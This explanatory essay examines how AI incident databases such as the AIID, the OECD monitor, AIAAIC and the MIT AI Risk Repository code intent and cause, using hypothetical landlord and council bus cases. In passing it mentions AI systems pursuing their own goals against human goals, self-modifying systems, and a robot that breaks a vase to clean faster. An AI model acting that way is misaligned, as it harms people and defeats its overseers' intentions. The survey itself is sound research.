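# How AI incident databases classify harm from systems that work as their operators intended

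## Incident records and the meanings of "intended"

An AI incident database records events in which an AI system contributed to harming people or nearly did. The AI Incident Database (AIID), which is public, opened in November 2020. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs another, which gathers its cases from the news media. Definitions differ on borderline cases. The AIID includes near misses, while the OECD's *Name it to tame it* puts harm that has not yet happened under "hazards".

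Researchers sort these records by cause, usually into accident, failure and misuse. Some harmful events fit none of these categories, because the system did what the organisation running it wanted and other people were harmed. People who design the categories disagree about whether such events need a separate category, and much of the disagreement is about what "intended" means.

The case for keeping incident records comes from aviation. Investigators have studied air crashes for decades, and deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970; the AIID cites that history as its model. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) expect incident records to help people find causes, hold someone accountable and prevent repeats. Researchers also look for patterns in the records, as Hoffmann did in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* to identify six ways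 in which AI causes harm. The records reach policymakers too. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science with over 100 contributing experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note that most evidence of harm from AI-generated fake content comes from incident databases rather than systematic measurement. Classification errors in the databases can therefore mislead both researchers and policymakers.

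### From news report to coded row

The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) distinguishes reports from incident IDs. A report is a source document, such as a news article, a court filing or a regulator's notice. An incident ID is the short record that an AIID editor writes based on one or more reports.

If a newspaper reports that a chatbot gave a stranger control of a customer's account, the editor checks that the story describes a specific event, that the harm would probably not have happened in much the same way without the AI system, that somebody suffered more than ordinary inconvenience, and that the event is not already in the database. The editor then saves the article's text, writes a cautious title, a date and a description of about 500 characters, and fills in four more fields for the developer, the deployer, the harmed or nearly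 harmed parties, and the systems involved. If ten more newspapers cover the story, their reports are added to the same record and still count as one incident.

Atherton and McGregor list "the editor's interpretation of intent" among the things a description should usually omit. Descriptions therefore tend to cover who did what to whom, but not whether they meant to, which is judged when the incident is coded.

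A scheme (many sources say taxonomy) is a set of fields with permitted values. Coding means assigning an incident a value in each field, which a person or a language model does after reading the reports. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University wrote one of the schemes on the AI Incident Database. One of its fields records whether the event was a test that users ran in controlled conditions. The coder enters "yes" if it was, "no" if it was not a test or if developers ran it, and "maybe" if the coder cannot tell. An intent field, which is coded in the same way, is any field that records whether the harm, *or the act that led to it*, was deliberate. The word "intended" can therefore be ambiguous, because a deliberate act can cause harm that nobody intended.

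The AIID hosts several classification schemes, on the assumption that reasonable people may classify the same event differently. According to Sidhu and colleagues, nobody has applied any of them to the whole database. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) write as practitioners and regard some uncertainty about the cause, severity and extent of harm as unavoidable.

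An intention belongs to somebody, so the roles must be defined before "intended" can mean much. The developer is whoever built, trained or supplied the AI system. The operator, whom the AIID and many others call the deployer, is whoever chose to use it in the setting where the harm occurred. Atherton and McGregor define that role broadly enough to include employers, schools, hospitals and attackers. A user is the person who directly controls the system or chats with it. The AIID has no separate field for users; depending on the event, an editor may enter one as the deployer or as a harmed party. The affected party is whoever is harmed, and that person may never have used the system or known that it existed.

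### What the word can attach to

In a hypothetical case, a landlord installs software that learns the heating pattern of a block of flats and reduces the heating to save fuel. The bill falls by a fifth, but on frosty nights the top-floor flats drop to 12 degrees, and an elderly tenant goes to hospital with hypothermia.

The landlord intended to deploy the software, since nobody installed it by mistake. He also intended what it did, which was to reduce the building's fuel use. It is unclear from the story so far whether he intended the harm.

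An operator can also intend the deployment, the function and the harm in other combinations. If a faulty sensor had led the software to shut the boiler down altogether, the landlord would have intended the deployment but not the function. If a contractor had left a trial version running all winter by mistake, nobody would have intended the deployment, even though the software did its job. A coder who enters "intentional" could be describing the deployment, the function or the harm, so two coders can agree on every fact about the landlord and still enter opposite values.

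The classification also depends on whose intention the coder considers. If the developer had sold the software for empty offices, under a licence that prohibited its use in homes, the operator would have intended this use but the developer would not.

### Grades of intent towards harm

Jeremy Bentham, in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), observed that a person can intend an act without intending its consequences, as when someone means to touch another person and happens to hurt him. He called a consequence *directly* intentional if the prospect of it helped motivate the person to act, and *obliquely* intentional if the person thought it likely but acted for other reasons.

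Bentham counted means as well as ends as directly intended, which matters for commercial deployments, where hardly anyone wants harm for its own sake. Suppose the landlord chills the flats of tenants on old, cheap leases to make them leave. The cold is his means of getting them out, so he intends it directly, even if he takes no pleasure in it. If he only wants to save on fuel, his intention towards the cold is oblique, because his plan would succeed just as well if the tenants somehow stayed warm.

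The Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a template for US criminal statutes, defines four mental states. A person acts *purposely* towards a result if their conscious object is to cause it. They act *knowingly* if they are aware that it is practically certain to follow. They act *recklessly* if they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk of it, and *negligently* if they should have been aware of such a risk but were not. Recklessness and negligence both require a gross lapse.

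| What the landlord had in mind | Model Penal Code | Bentham |
|---|---|---|
| He set the software to chill the top floor so that tenants on old leases would leave | Purpose | Direct |
| The installer's simulation showed the top floor at 12 degrees on every frosty night; he wanted the savings and went ahead | Knowledge | Oblique |
| The installer warned him that the top floor might get dangerously cold; he did not ask how cold, and switched it on | Recklessness | Oblique if he thought it likely |
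| He never gave the top floor a thought, though any competent building manager would have | Negligence | Unintentional |
| A careful survey predicted safe temperatures; forty years earlier a builder had left the insulation out of one wall, behind the plaster | None of the four | Unintentional |

The software, the fuel bill, the cold flat and the hospital stay are the same in every row. The harm in the three middle rows can be called an "accepted cost", because the operator foresaw it, or plainly could have, and went ahead without aiming at it. The term fits the negligent landlord only loosely, since he never considered the harm he was accepting.

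The grade also depends on how one describes the harm and on the scale of the deployment. The landlord with the simulation knew that the flats would be cold but not that a tenant would end up in hospital, so he was at most reckless about the hypothermia. A company that runs the same software in five thousand blocks can be practically certain that somebody will fall ill, even if it does not know who, so it would be causing illness knowingly rather than recklessly. Many AI deployments operate on a scale closer to the company's than the landlord's.

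Where a criminal statute names no mental state, the Model Penal Code's default is that recklessness is enough for guilt and negligence is not, so the default requires far less than purpose. A coder who can choose only "intentional" or "unintentional" also has to draw a line, and everyday usage gives little guidance about where. Criminal law is also hard to borrow from because it mostly considers one person's state of mind, while operators are often organisations. The director who signs off on a system may not have seen the simulation that the engineer read or the savings that the accountant saw.

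### The intended-but-harmful deployment

Here, a deployment is intended but harmful if the system works as its operator wants, harms other people by doing so, and has not been subverted by an outsider. The landlord's deployment qualifies in every row of the table, because the definition doesn't depend on whether he aims to cause the cold, accepts it as a side effect or fails to foresee it.

The system must perform as its operator wants, which excludes failures, meaning errors, malfunctions and biased outputs that depart from what the system was meant to do. The developer's wishes do not matter, so a case still qualifies if a landlord breaks the software licence. The harm must fall on someone other than the operator. The clause about outsiders excludes cases in which a stranger manipulates a chatbot into handing over an account, which Atherton and McGregor class under security.

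This definition describes how harm is caused without settling whether anyone is to blame, so it covers both crimes and conduct that many people would defend. A fraudster who clones a voice to empty a bank account is an operator whose system does exactly what they want. A hospital may adopt a triage tool knowing that some patients will wait longer, because more of the others will live.

### Accident, misuse and structure

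*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), a research agenda on accidents, defines them as "unintended and harmful behavior" that may emerge from poor design. In its fuller definition, a designer has an objective in mind, but the system meant to achieve it produces "harmful and unexpected results". The paper sorts accidents by where the design went wrong. The designer may specify the wrong objective, or may know the right one when checking it often enough would take too many resources. Even with the right objective, the system may behave badly because of poor training data or a model that cannot represent the problem. The paper's recurring example is a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way.

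A list of related problems near the end includes a line on deliberate harm, which it calls "abuse". A footnote distinguishes abuse, in which an adversary uses a machine-learning system to carry out an attack, from security, which concerns an adversary's attacks on a legitimate system.

The accident half of this fits cases in which the designer would regret the outcome, such as the broken vase, where a better objective would have suited everyone. Amodei and colleagues came close to the landlord's case when they called avoiding side effects a proxy for avoiding negative externalities, the economists' term for costs that fall on people outside a transaction. But an externality need not be a design error. The heating software may have exactly the objective that its operator would have written with full information, even though the tenant would have written a different one. *Concrete Problems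 in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) later compared three of the original problems with real deployments to find aspects that current frameworks do not adequately address.

In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) describe the division of AI risks into misuse and accidents as the prevailing approach in the field. Accidents come from systems "behaving in unintended ways", and misuse from people who use AI "in an unethical manner", most clearly when they are malicious. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argue that both categories consider only the last step in the causal chain. They propose adding a structural perspective, which looks at how a technology changes people's incentives and options, and at how existing incentives shape the technology. Their example is the European railway system before the First World War. The trains ran "just as intended", but on one reading of the war's origins,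 their interlocking timetables pushed governments towards rapid, all-or-nothing mobilisation.

They distinguish the perspectives by asking how the risk would change if one agent behaved differently. With misuse or an accident, the harm could become much less likely, but in many structural cases the risk would stay about the same.

The fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018 is their example of incentives contributing to an apparent accident. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but later investigations showed that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, and that engineers had purposely turned off the emergency brake. The engineers feared that an over-sensitive car would look bad beside competitors' cars, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive. The case also poses a problem for the definition above, because the engineers wanted the brake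 off, but nobody wanted a car that hits pedestrians, and most people would still call the crash a failure.

In the 2026 safety report, Bengio and colleagues group risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. They say that the groups are neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive, and they designed them for general-purpose AI, so it is not a flaw in their work that a landlord's boiler fits none of them. Trying to classify it is still instructive, because people use similar categories for incidents.

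Their glossary defines a malfunction as a failure to operate as the developer or user intended. The heating software operated as both intended, so it did not malfunction by this definition. Their chapter on risks is looser and also counts systems that "behave in unexpected and harmful ways". Under that wording, the software would count as malfunctioning for the landlord who never thought about the top floor but not for the one who had read the simulation, although it did the same thing in both buildings.

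Malicious use means using a system to cause harm intentionally, so the term covers the landlord who wants his tenants out. Whether it covers the landlord who merely knew depends on whether oblique intention counts, and the word "malicious" is a reason not to count it. Definitions of misuse differ on this point. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's phrase "unethical manner" could cover the knowing landlord and probably the reckless one. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, which draws on their work, describes misuse as use for "some malicious purpose", which would exclude both.

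Systemic risks arise from widespread deployment across society and the economy, so cold flats in a single block don't qualify. They might if every landlord in the city bought the software, even though each tenant's case would be the same. The counterfactual test also suggests that the harm isn't structural, since this landlord could have ended it by changing a setting. It would suggest the opposite if landlords who kept their tenants warm were being driven out of business by competition.

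Companion apps raise the same problem, and the safety report does cover them. Some developers tune these apps for engagement, and studies have found that the apps can foster psychological dependence. The apps are working as the companies intend. Bengio and colleagues discuss them in a section on manipulation, under malicious use, but describe the effect as unintended and refer readers to a section on human autonomy, under systemic risks.

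The AIID's own guide uses slightly different lenses (misuse, failure and security) and defines failure more broadly. For Atherton and McGregor, a system fails when it does something harmful "contrary to the intended task or reasonable expectations". A tenant can reasonably expect heating in January. If her expectations are the ones that count, the software failed, even though its operator didn't object to anything it did.

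## The view that harm should be recorded whatever the intent

The five landlords in the table of mental states differ mainly in what they knew or wanted. A local newspaper is unlikely to have seen the evidence of that, which is a simulation, a warning or a private wish. An editor who admits cases by harm and causal role can still open a record when the story appears, while one who admits them by intent must first work out which landlord she is dealing with.

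The AIID has limited means of establishing intent, which is a strong practical reason to leave it out of the admission rule. The database relies on what others have published, and Atherton and McGregor state as its governing principle that it records allegations and "does not independently adjudicate every factual claim". Its editors cannot compel a company to hand over emails or question the director who signed the contract. Courts can, but many lawsuits end in a settlement without any admission, and the guide's advice is then to keep calling the wrongdoing alleged. Requiring a finding on motive would therefore often keep incidents out of the database indefinitely.

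The cases lost under an intent rule would be a biased sample. An operator holds the best evidence of its own motives and usually has legal reasons to keep it private, so the rule would favour operators whose emails never leaked. It would also make the collection unstable. If the landlord's emails came out in court three years later, his case might have to be added to the database or removed from it. Under a rule based on harm, an editor would add the court filing to the existing record.

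The AIID's founders chose the word "incident" with intentional harms in mind. In *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, a talk to a workshop at the US standards institute NIST, McGregor (2026) recalled that "Accidents, failures, malfunctions" was unsuitable as a name for what began as a spreadsheet, because the phrase "doesn't cover intended harms". That may have meant only scams and similar harms, but the broader word can also cover harm from a landlord's system that works as intended.

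### Five questions, none of them about motive

The AI Incident Database describes its admission criteria as adaptive, meaning that editors accept or reject reports under rules that keep growing. The current rules centre on a test of five questions. It requires the specific event, causal link and harm that the editor looked for in the chatbot story, as well as an identifiable AI system, though not the exact model, and at least one source good enough to support the essentials. A near miss counts if something outside the system prevented the harm, so the landlord's case would qualify if a caretaker had noticed the cold and overridden the software in time. It usually wouldn't qualify if the software's own minimum temperature setting had prevented the harm.

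Atherton and McGregor call the causal question of what would have happened without the system a but-for test. The system need not be the main cause of the harm, and calling it "implicated" does not imply a technical defect or a breach of the law. They list "the automation of a consequential decision", which requires no error, as one way a system can be implicated.

The but-for test is harder to apply to working deployments than to breakdowns. An editor has to judge what the operator would have done without the software, which depends on what he wanted, so she has to consider motive to decide cause. The landlord who wanted to save fuel could not have found the savings by hand, so without the software the top floor would probably have stayed warm, and his case passes the test. The landlord who wanted his tenants out could have turned down a few radiator valves, so much the same harm might have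 happened anyway. A strict editor could reject his case on the grounds that AI made no difference, although his conduct is the worst of the five. She could avoid that result by deciding that turning down the valves would not have chilled the flats in "substantially the same way".

By default, the guide includes documented harm, "whether accidental, negligent, malicious, or institutionally produced". The guide's definitions don't include "institutionally produced", but its most natural meaning is harm that an organisation causes by carrying out its own policy, and other parts of the guide support that reading. For instance, a policy concern becomes an incident once an identifiable person or group is subject to a consequential decision, such as a denial, ranking, investigation or allocation, even if the decision isn't mistaken. Atherton and McGregor also supply model titles for new records.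 The one for algorithmic decisions, in which a deployer's system "allegedly" denied or screened out a group of people, is separate from the ones for technical failure and misuse.

The rules therefore admit deployments that cause harm while working as intended, provided that somebody has documented a specific event. This condition affects how many such deployments the database includes. Atherton and McGregor themselves warn that harms "unfolding as ordinary administration" may be underrepresented.

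The guide's advice to keep the editor's interpretation of intent out of descriptions does not rule out mentioning intent. If the tenants sued and claimed that the landlord had chilled their flats to drive them out, an editor could presumably report the claim with an "allegedly", as she would a disputed injury. The difficulty of judging motive is therefore a good reason not to make it a condition of entry, but a weaker reason to have no field for it. The AIID already attributes disputed claims about harm and causation to a source, and it could do the same for disputed motive. However, such a field might mostly show which operators had been sued.

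### The three lenses and a bus network

The landlord is an awkward test for the AIID guide's lenses of misuse, failure and security, because some versions of his conduct are close to criminal and a housing code might forbid all of them. A clearer case is a hypothetical council that must run its buses on a smaller budget. It buys software that forecasts passenger numbers and proposes a new network. The forecasts are accurate, the council consults the public and adopts the plan lawfully, and it saves the money on schedule. One estate loses its only bus service. Several residents need dialysis three times a week, some of them start to miss sessions, and one falls seriously ill.

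Security does not fit, because nobody attacked anything. Atherton and McGregor describe misuse as a case in which a person or organisation "intentionally uses AI to cause or facilitate harm". The council used the software intentionally and harm followed, but the phrase most naturally means that harm was the purpose, or at least part of the plan. In their example, a deepfake used in a scam counts as misuse even if the generator worked as designed. Misuse can therefore involve a working system, but it seems to require an operator with bad intentions.

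The remaining label, failure, would have to be justified by the guide's other criterion, reasonable expectations, because the software did its intended task. A resident might reasonably expect a council to keep a bus running to the hospital, but her complaint would be about the council's priorities, and calling it a software failure would mislead anyone looking for a bug.

The bus plan still gets into the database, because the lenses are optional aids to analysis and the admission test doesn't depend on them. It would fit less easily into the three-way division in McGregor's talk, where misuse covers intentional harms, "accidents, failures, malfunctions, hazards" covers unintentional ones, and security covers attacks on AI systems. The council did not intend the missed dialysis, so it would go under unintentional harms. McGregor had rejected most of the names in that group for the database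 as a whole.

### "Development, use or malfunction"

The OECD also admits cases by harm and causal role. In the definition that Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, set out, an AI incident is an event or series of events in which the "development, use or malfunction" of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to harm of one of four kinds:

- injury or harm to people's health
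- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

The bus plan meets this definition because the council's use of the software led indirectly to harm to health. Nothing malfunctioned, but the definition doesn't require a malfunction, which is only one of three alternatives.

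Perset and Aranda explain that "use" includes uses outside a system's intended purposes and "intentional or unintentional misuse". This clarification extends the ordinary meaning of "use", which already covers using a system for its intended purpose. The definition therefore still includes proper use, even though the clarification lists only departures from it. Perset and Aranda could have written "misuse" if they had wanted to restrict the definition to that.

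Lawfulness matters more for some kinds of harm than for others. A sick patient has suffered harm to health whether or not the council broke the law, but someone denied a loan or a school place by an accurate and lawful algorithm may have suffered no violation of rights. The case would then have to count as another kind of harm, such as harm to property, in which Perset and Aranda include financial harm.

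### Which box to tick

A year after the definition of an incident, *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) set out 29 criteria for reporting one, narrowed down from 88 in four existing resources, including the AIID and an OECD portal on product recalls. Reporters must complete seven: the title, the description, how the AI system relates to the incident, who is submitting the report, supporting material, severity and type of harm. The rest are optional, and none of the 29 is specifically about whether anyone intended the harm.

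Criterion 3, which covers how the system relates to the incident, comes closest to a field for cause. Reporters may select several of its seven options and explain each in their own words. An annex defines the first six options.

| Option | Definition in the annex | Does the bus plan fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Direct cause | The system is the primary reason for the incident, "due to a malfunction or erroneous output" | No, since the forecasts were accurate |
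| Contributing factor | The system had a "supportive or secondary role" | Yes, if the council's decision was the main cause |
| Failure to act | The system missed a problem that people expected it to handle | No |
| Overreliance and intentional misuse | A user depended on the system without proper oversight, or deliberately misused it | Only if councillors approved the plan without scrutiny |
| Human error | A developer, operator or user made a mistake | Only if the reporter considers this an "inappropriate application" of the software |
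| Failure to comply with legal frameworks | The system works as intended but breaks the law | No |
| Other | Left to the reporter | Yes |

Reporters can choose "direct cause" only if something went wrong, even when the system was the main cause of the harm. Ticking "contributing factor" instead describes the software's part as secondary. That is defensible in the council's case, because elected people made the decision. It would be much harder to defend if the software cut the routes automatically.

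Perset and colleagues knew that a working system can be involved in an incident. Four of their definitions, those of intentional misuse, developer error, operator error and legal non-compliance, include phrases to the effect that the system functions as intended. In each, a person has done something malicious, mistaken or unlawful with the working system. The annex has no equivalent definition for an operator who acts competently, lawfully and without malice but still harms people.

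The OECD's *From deepfake scams to biased AI*, a blog post that introduces the framework, reflects the same thinking in three examples that each involve a culprit or a defect. It opens with a fraudster who posed as Brad Pitt and took 830,000 euros from a woman. It then illustrates flawed design with a hiring tool that discriminated against women, and mistakes with a man who spent ten days in jail after a false facial recognition match.

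One example in the annex is wider than the definition it illustrates. For intentional misuse, Perset and colleagues describe a facial recognition system developed for security and then used to surveil people without their consent. The operator may well have thought the surveillance justified. A reporter who followed this example could file many harmful deployments that worked as the operator intended under misuse, as long as the operator had departed from the developer's purpose. The council's deployment would not qualify, because the council had not departed from that purpose.

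The form would split the landlords' cases among several options. A reporter would probably tick intentional misuse for the landlord who wanted his tenants out and human error for the one who never thought about the top floor. Legal non-compliance would apply to any landlord who broke a housing code, and only "contributing factor" or "other" would fit the careful landlord with the hidden gap in his insulation. This is useful to a regulator interested in fault, but someone who wanted to know how often heating software makes tenants ill would have to gather the cases from several options. The choice also depends on who is reporting, because the tenant and the landlord would be unlikely to tick the same boxes.

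Criterion 13 comes closer to intent. It is an optional checkbox, with space for a short explanation, for incidents linked to the use of a system in an "unintended/wrongful way". Unintended use and wrongful use are different. A landlord who installs office software in flats against its licence is using it in a way the developer did not intend, which may or may not be wrongful. If he uses the software's ordinary zone controls to force tenants out by making their flats cold, he is acting wrongfully with a feature that works as the developer meant it to. The same box covers both cases, so a reader cannot tell which one is meant unless the reporter explains. The form also has a single field for the organisations that "developed and/or deployed" the system, which makes it harder to tell whose intentions the reporter had in mind.

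For the bus plan, the reporter would leave the box empty. But reporters can also skip the question, which is optional, so an empty box does not show that a system was used as intended, and nobody could pick out the council's case by searching for reports without a tick.

The best option for the council is probably "other", with an explanation. Perset and colleagues say their list is not exhaustive and invite reporters to add missing links. They also expect national authorities to adapt the form, so a country could add an option for lawful deployments that work as intended. Until a country does, reporters can describe such cases in full, but researchers would have to read the free text to count them.

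The framework has not visibly changed what the OECD's monitor records about cause. Perset and colleagues wanted the monitor to accept reports from the public and to tag its news stories with the framework's criteria. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, public submission is still under development, and language models fill in the title, summary, type of harm, severity, affected stakeholders, country and industry, "among others". None of the named fields is for cause or intent, and the 2025 paper had already listed all of them except the title and summary as recorded by the monitor.

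### Admitting controversies

A third collection, AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies), is an independent public-interest repository that admits a wider range of incidents. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues, 2026) reports that it holds more than 2,200 incidents covered by the media. Its annotations cover sectors, technologies, the purposes of systems and their effects on individuals, society, the environment and providers. An extension classifies harms into 9 categories and 69 sub-categories. A system's purpose does not show whether its operator intended the harm, since a council can use a system to plan bus routes with or without meaning to deprive some people of theirs.

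AIAAIC accepts reports of controversies as well as incidents. In its submission form, *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy*, it says it is particularly interested in demonstrable harm and in controversies or backlashes to which a system's opacity, "actual or perceived", seems to have contributed. If residents protested against the bus plan and the council refused to explain how the software had chosen the routes, the dispute alone would appear to qualify, before anyone had shown that a patient missed a session. The software could be a simple set of fixed rules, since AIAAIC covers algorithms and automation as well as AI.

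AIAAIC's approach suits systems that work as intended. A car crash is an event to report even if nobody argues about it, but when a council or company carries out a policy, the first public sign of harm may be an argument over whether the policy was fair. AIAAIC can record the case at that stage, whereas the AIID's editors would treat general criticism without an identifiable harm as outside their scope.

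The drawback is that admission depends on somebody complaining publicly. A well-organised neighbourhood can turn a small inconvenience into a controversy, while people who are ill, poor or afraid of their employer may suffer a serious harm without complaining. AIAAIC's total therefore includes both harms and disputes, and a rise could mean more of either.

### Finding the records again

A case can be in a database and still be hard to find. Suppose the AIID holds fifty deployments like the council's among its thousands of reports, and a legislator wants to know how common they are. She can search by organisation, type of system and the kind of people harmed. A search for public agencies would return both the bus plan and cases where an agency's software broke down, and those fields would not distinguish between them. Grouping reports by theme does not solve this problem. The OECD's *Trends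 in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) groups the monitor's reports into 14 clusters, with themes such as synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks and privacy. An accidental leak and a deliberate programme of surveillance could both belong under privacy.

This is a serious objection to a collection meant to influence policy, because a legislator is unlikely to act on fifty cases that nobody can pick out. McGregor seems to accept part of it, since he defended a broad name for the database but ended his talk by urging his audience to "be specific about your incident types".

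Defenders of broad admission can reply that admitting a case and labelling it are separate jobs, which different people can do years apart. Anyone can later label a case that editors kept, but a case they turned away is hard to recover. The AIID separates the two jobs by letting outside groups contribute classification schemes. Its *RAIC AIID Taxonomy Policy* sets standards for these schemes, such as a machine-readable format and, ideally, a way to translate their categories into those of other schemes.

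People have already labelled old records in this way. Simon Mylius used automated classification to apply a scheme from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a collection of published AI risks, to incidents in the AI Incident Database. The scheme includes a field for intent, and the database lists 283 of the incidents under malicious actors and misuse and 261 under AI system safety, failures and limitations. For *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025), researchers labelled 202 existing AIAAIC cases themselves, including some that were still under investigation or had only attracted public criticism.

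The reply is right about what can be done, but the work still has to be done, and no scheme yet covers the whole AIID, as Sidhu and colleagues noted. Even the database's own field for the systems involved has gaps in older records, and Atherton and McGregor do not require editors to fill them every time they revise an entry.

Later labels also depend on what the archive has kept. The AIID stores the full text of its reports, so a coder who wants to know what the council foresaw can consult them if the editor has left motive out of the 500-character description. Editors can also attach a court filing years after the event. In the OECD's monitor, a language model writes an event's metadata from three articles, and the system adds new articles to the event for only four days. The OECD warns that the monitor is likely to treat later articles as separate events, so a council memo that surfaced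 a year later would probably never be added to the original record.

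## The view that "intentional" and "unintentional" are enough

The simplest label a coder can give an admitted case is "intentional" or "unintentional". The causal taxonomy of the MIT AI Risk Repository uses these two labels, plus "other" for cases that fit neither. Sidhu and colleagues consider it perhaps the most prominent scheme for classifying causes. An incident tracker at MIT and a much larger dataset of news reports both use the taxonomy.

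The causal taxonomy began as a way of sorting risks. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) merged existing lists of AI risks into one database, which by March 2026 held 1,725 risks from 74 documents. The causal taxonomy classifies where each risk comes from, with one value in each of three fields. A separate domain taxonomy classifies the kind of hazard or harm.

| Field | Main values | Other |
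|---|---|---|
| Entity | Human or AI, depending on whose "decision or action" causes the risk | The risk arises from human-AI interaction, or the entity is ambiguous or unspecified |
| Intent | Intentional: "due to an expected outcome from pursuing a goal". Unintentional: "due to an unexpected outcome from pursuing a goal" | The source does not clearly specify the intentionality |
| Timing | Before deployment, or after developers have trained and deployed the model | Both phases, or no clear time |

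### What somebody has to expect

The MIT definition of "intentional" depends on what somebody expected. In the table of mental states, it covers both the landlord who wanted his tenants out and the one who had read the simulation, who expected the cold even though he did not want it. The harm is unintentional in the cases of the landlord who never thought about the top floor and the one with the hidden gap in his insulation. If a deliberate act were enough, all five landlords would count as intentional, since each chose to switch the software on, while only the landlord who wanted his tenants out would count if the harm had to be the aim.

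The reckless landlord is harder to classify. The installer had warned him that the flats *might* get dangerously cold, but Slattery and colleagues do not specify how likely an outcome must be before it is "expected". A strict coder would probably enter "unintentional". "Intentional" would then require more than recklessness, which is the Model Penal Code's default minimum for guilt.

In their main definition, Slattery and colleagues write that an intentional risk occurs "due to" an expected outcome, but elsewhere they write that it occurs "as" one. Under the first wording, a risk might count as intentional if the operator expected something that then led to harm. Even the negligent landlord might meet that test, because he expected the boiler to burn less fuel. The second wording requires the operator to have expected the harm itself, and an example in the supplementary notes supports it.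 An AI system that inadvertently develops biases because of incomplete training data counts as unintentional, although its developers presumably expected to end up with a trained model. So "intentional" most plausibly means that somebody expected the harm.

That reading is easy to lose sight of. Slattery and colleagues themselves write of "Intentional decisions or actions" and "purposeful manipulation" when they discuss their results. The AI Incident Database's *List of taxonomies* gives the three values for intent without the definition, and a reader who sees only the word "intentional" will probably take it to mean that somebody wanted the harm.

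The expectation also has to belong to someone, and the entity field affects who that is. Slattery and colleagues describe the outcome as that of "an entity pursuing a goal", and the entity can be an AI system. They code 51% of the risks in their category for AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals as both AI-caused and intentional. If a coder decides that the heating software caused the cold, the coder must then ask whether the cold was an expected result of the software's goal, which is an odd question to ask about a thermostat. If the coder chooses "human", the expectation is a person's, but the value does not distinguish the landlord from the developer who had prohibited use in homes.

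### From "on purpose" to "expected"

Slattery and colleagues adapted their taxonomy from Yampolskiy (2015), in *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI*, which appeared at a workshop in 2016. Yampolskiy wanted to know how an AI system comes to be dangerous. He crossed two stages, before and after deployment, with four causes:

- on purpose, meaning deliberate actions
- by mistake, meaning side effects of poor design
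- the environment, such as a cosmic ray that flips a bit in the hardware
- independently, meaning that the system modifies itself

This gives eight pathways. A computer virus is made dangerous on purpose before deployment. A system meant to cure cancer is made dangerous on purpose after deployment if a hacker flips a sign in its objective so that it maximises cancer cases.

Yampolskiy worried most about malevolent design, and he had malicious people in mind for the "on purpose" column. *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (2016), a follow-up, attributes the cases in that column to "deliberate actions of not-so-ethical people". A council that cuts a bus route doesn't obviously belong in that column.

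Yampolskiy considered systems that work as their makers want but that other people regard as harmful. His examples are an AI that the Islamic State correctly designs to enforce Sharia law and one that the West correctly designs to enforce liberal democracy. He classified both as "by mistake". This is odd, since neither group would have made a mistake by its own standards, but he conceded that most problems could fit several of his categories.

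Slattery and colleagues coded risks by splitting Yampolskiy's causes into two fields, one for the source of a risk and one for the intent behind it. The intent field first had five values, including "intentional", for risks from "intentional action", and "unintentional", for "unintended consequences, mistakes, or side effects". The case of the landlord who had read the simulation fits both, because he acted deliberately and the cold was a side effect. After trials, they cut the field to three values, reasoning that most risks that were clearly described fitted one of the two main ones. Two coders then objected that the definitions of intent were not specific enough, and the group rewrote them in terms of expected outcomes.

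The stated aim of the rewrite was to make the definitions more detailed and less circular. It also changed the classification of side effects that the operator foresaw and accepted, which could previously count as unintentional and are now intentional. The scheme therefore counts at least the clearest cases of what Bentham called oblique intention as intentional.

### How a language model applies it

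The code "other" means something different for incidents than for risks. Slattery and colleagues recorded each risk as the document presented it and tried not to infer intent. They used "other" when a description allowed for both intentional and unintentional causes. An incident was either intentional or unintentional, so "other" mostly has to mean that nobody knows which. Sidhu and colleagues list the mismatch between forward-looking risk categories and records of past events as an open problem.

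The MIT AI Incident Tracker applies the taxonomy to records from the AI Incident Database. Mylius (2025), in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, described how it worked in April of that year. The tool takes the raw reports on an incident and makes two calls to Claude Sonnet, a language model:

1. In the first call, the model summarises the incident, identifies the reported harms, and assigns a domain, a subdomain and the three causal values.
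2. In the second call, the model rates the severity of each harm. It sees only a structured list of the harms, because commentary in the original reports had contributed to errors.

The tool also stores a short justification for every decision and a confidence rating based on whether the reports contained enough information. The model classifies intent in the first call, when it still sees the commentary. A columnist's indignation could therefore affect whether the model classifies a landlord's conduct as intentional, although Mylius did not report testing for this.

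The company Arcola AI now runs the pipeline. The MIT AI Risk Repository says the pipeline agrees with expert consensus about as closely as two human experts agree with each other. The repository's undated summary of the results lists "about half" of all reported incidents as intentional and only 2% as occurring before deployment. It gives no overall figures for entity, but users can chart them.

The tracker's largest domain is malicious actors, ahead of system failures, and the vast majority of incidents in that domain are fraud, scams and targeted manipulation. The most common purpose of the systems involved is making deepfake videos. Much of the intentional half is therefore probably fraud and fakery. Some of it may involve companies that foresaw a harm and went ahead, but it's impossible to tell how much from the headline figure.

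### Eight causal types

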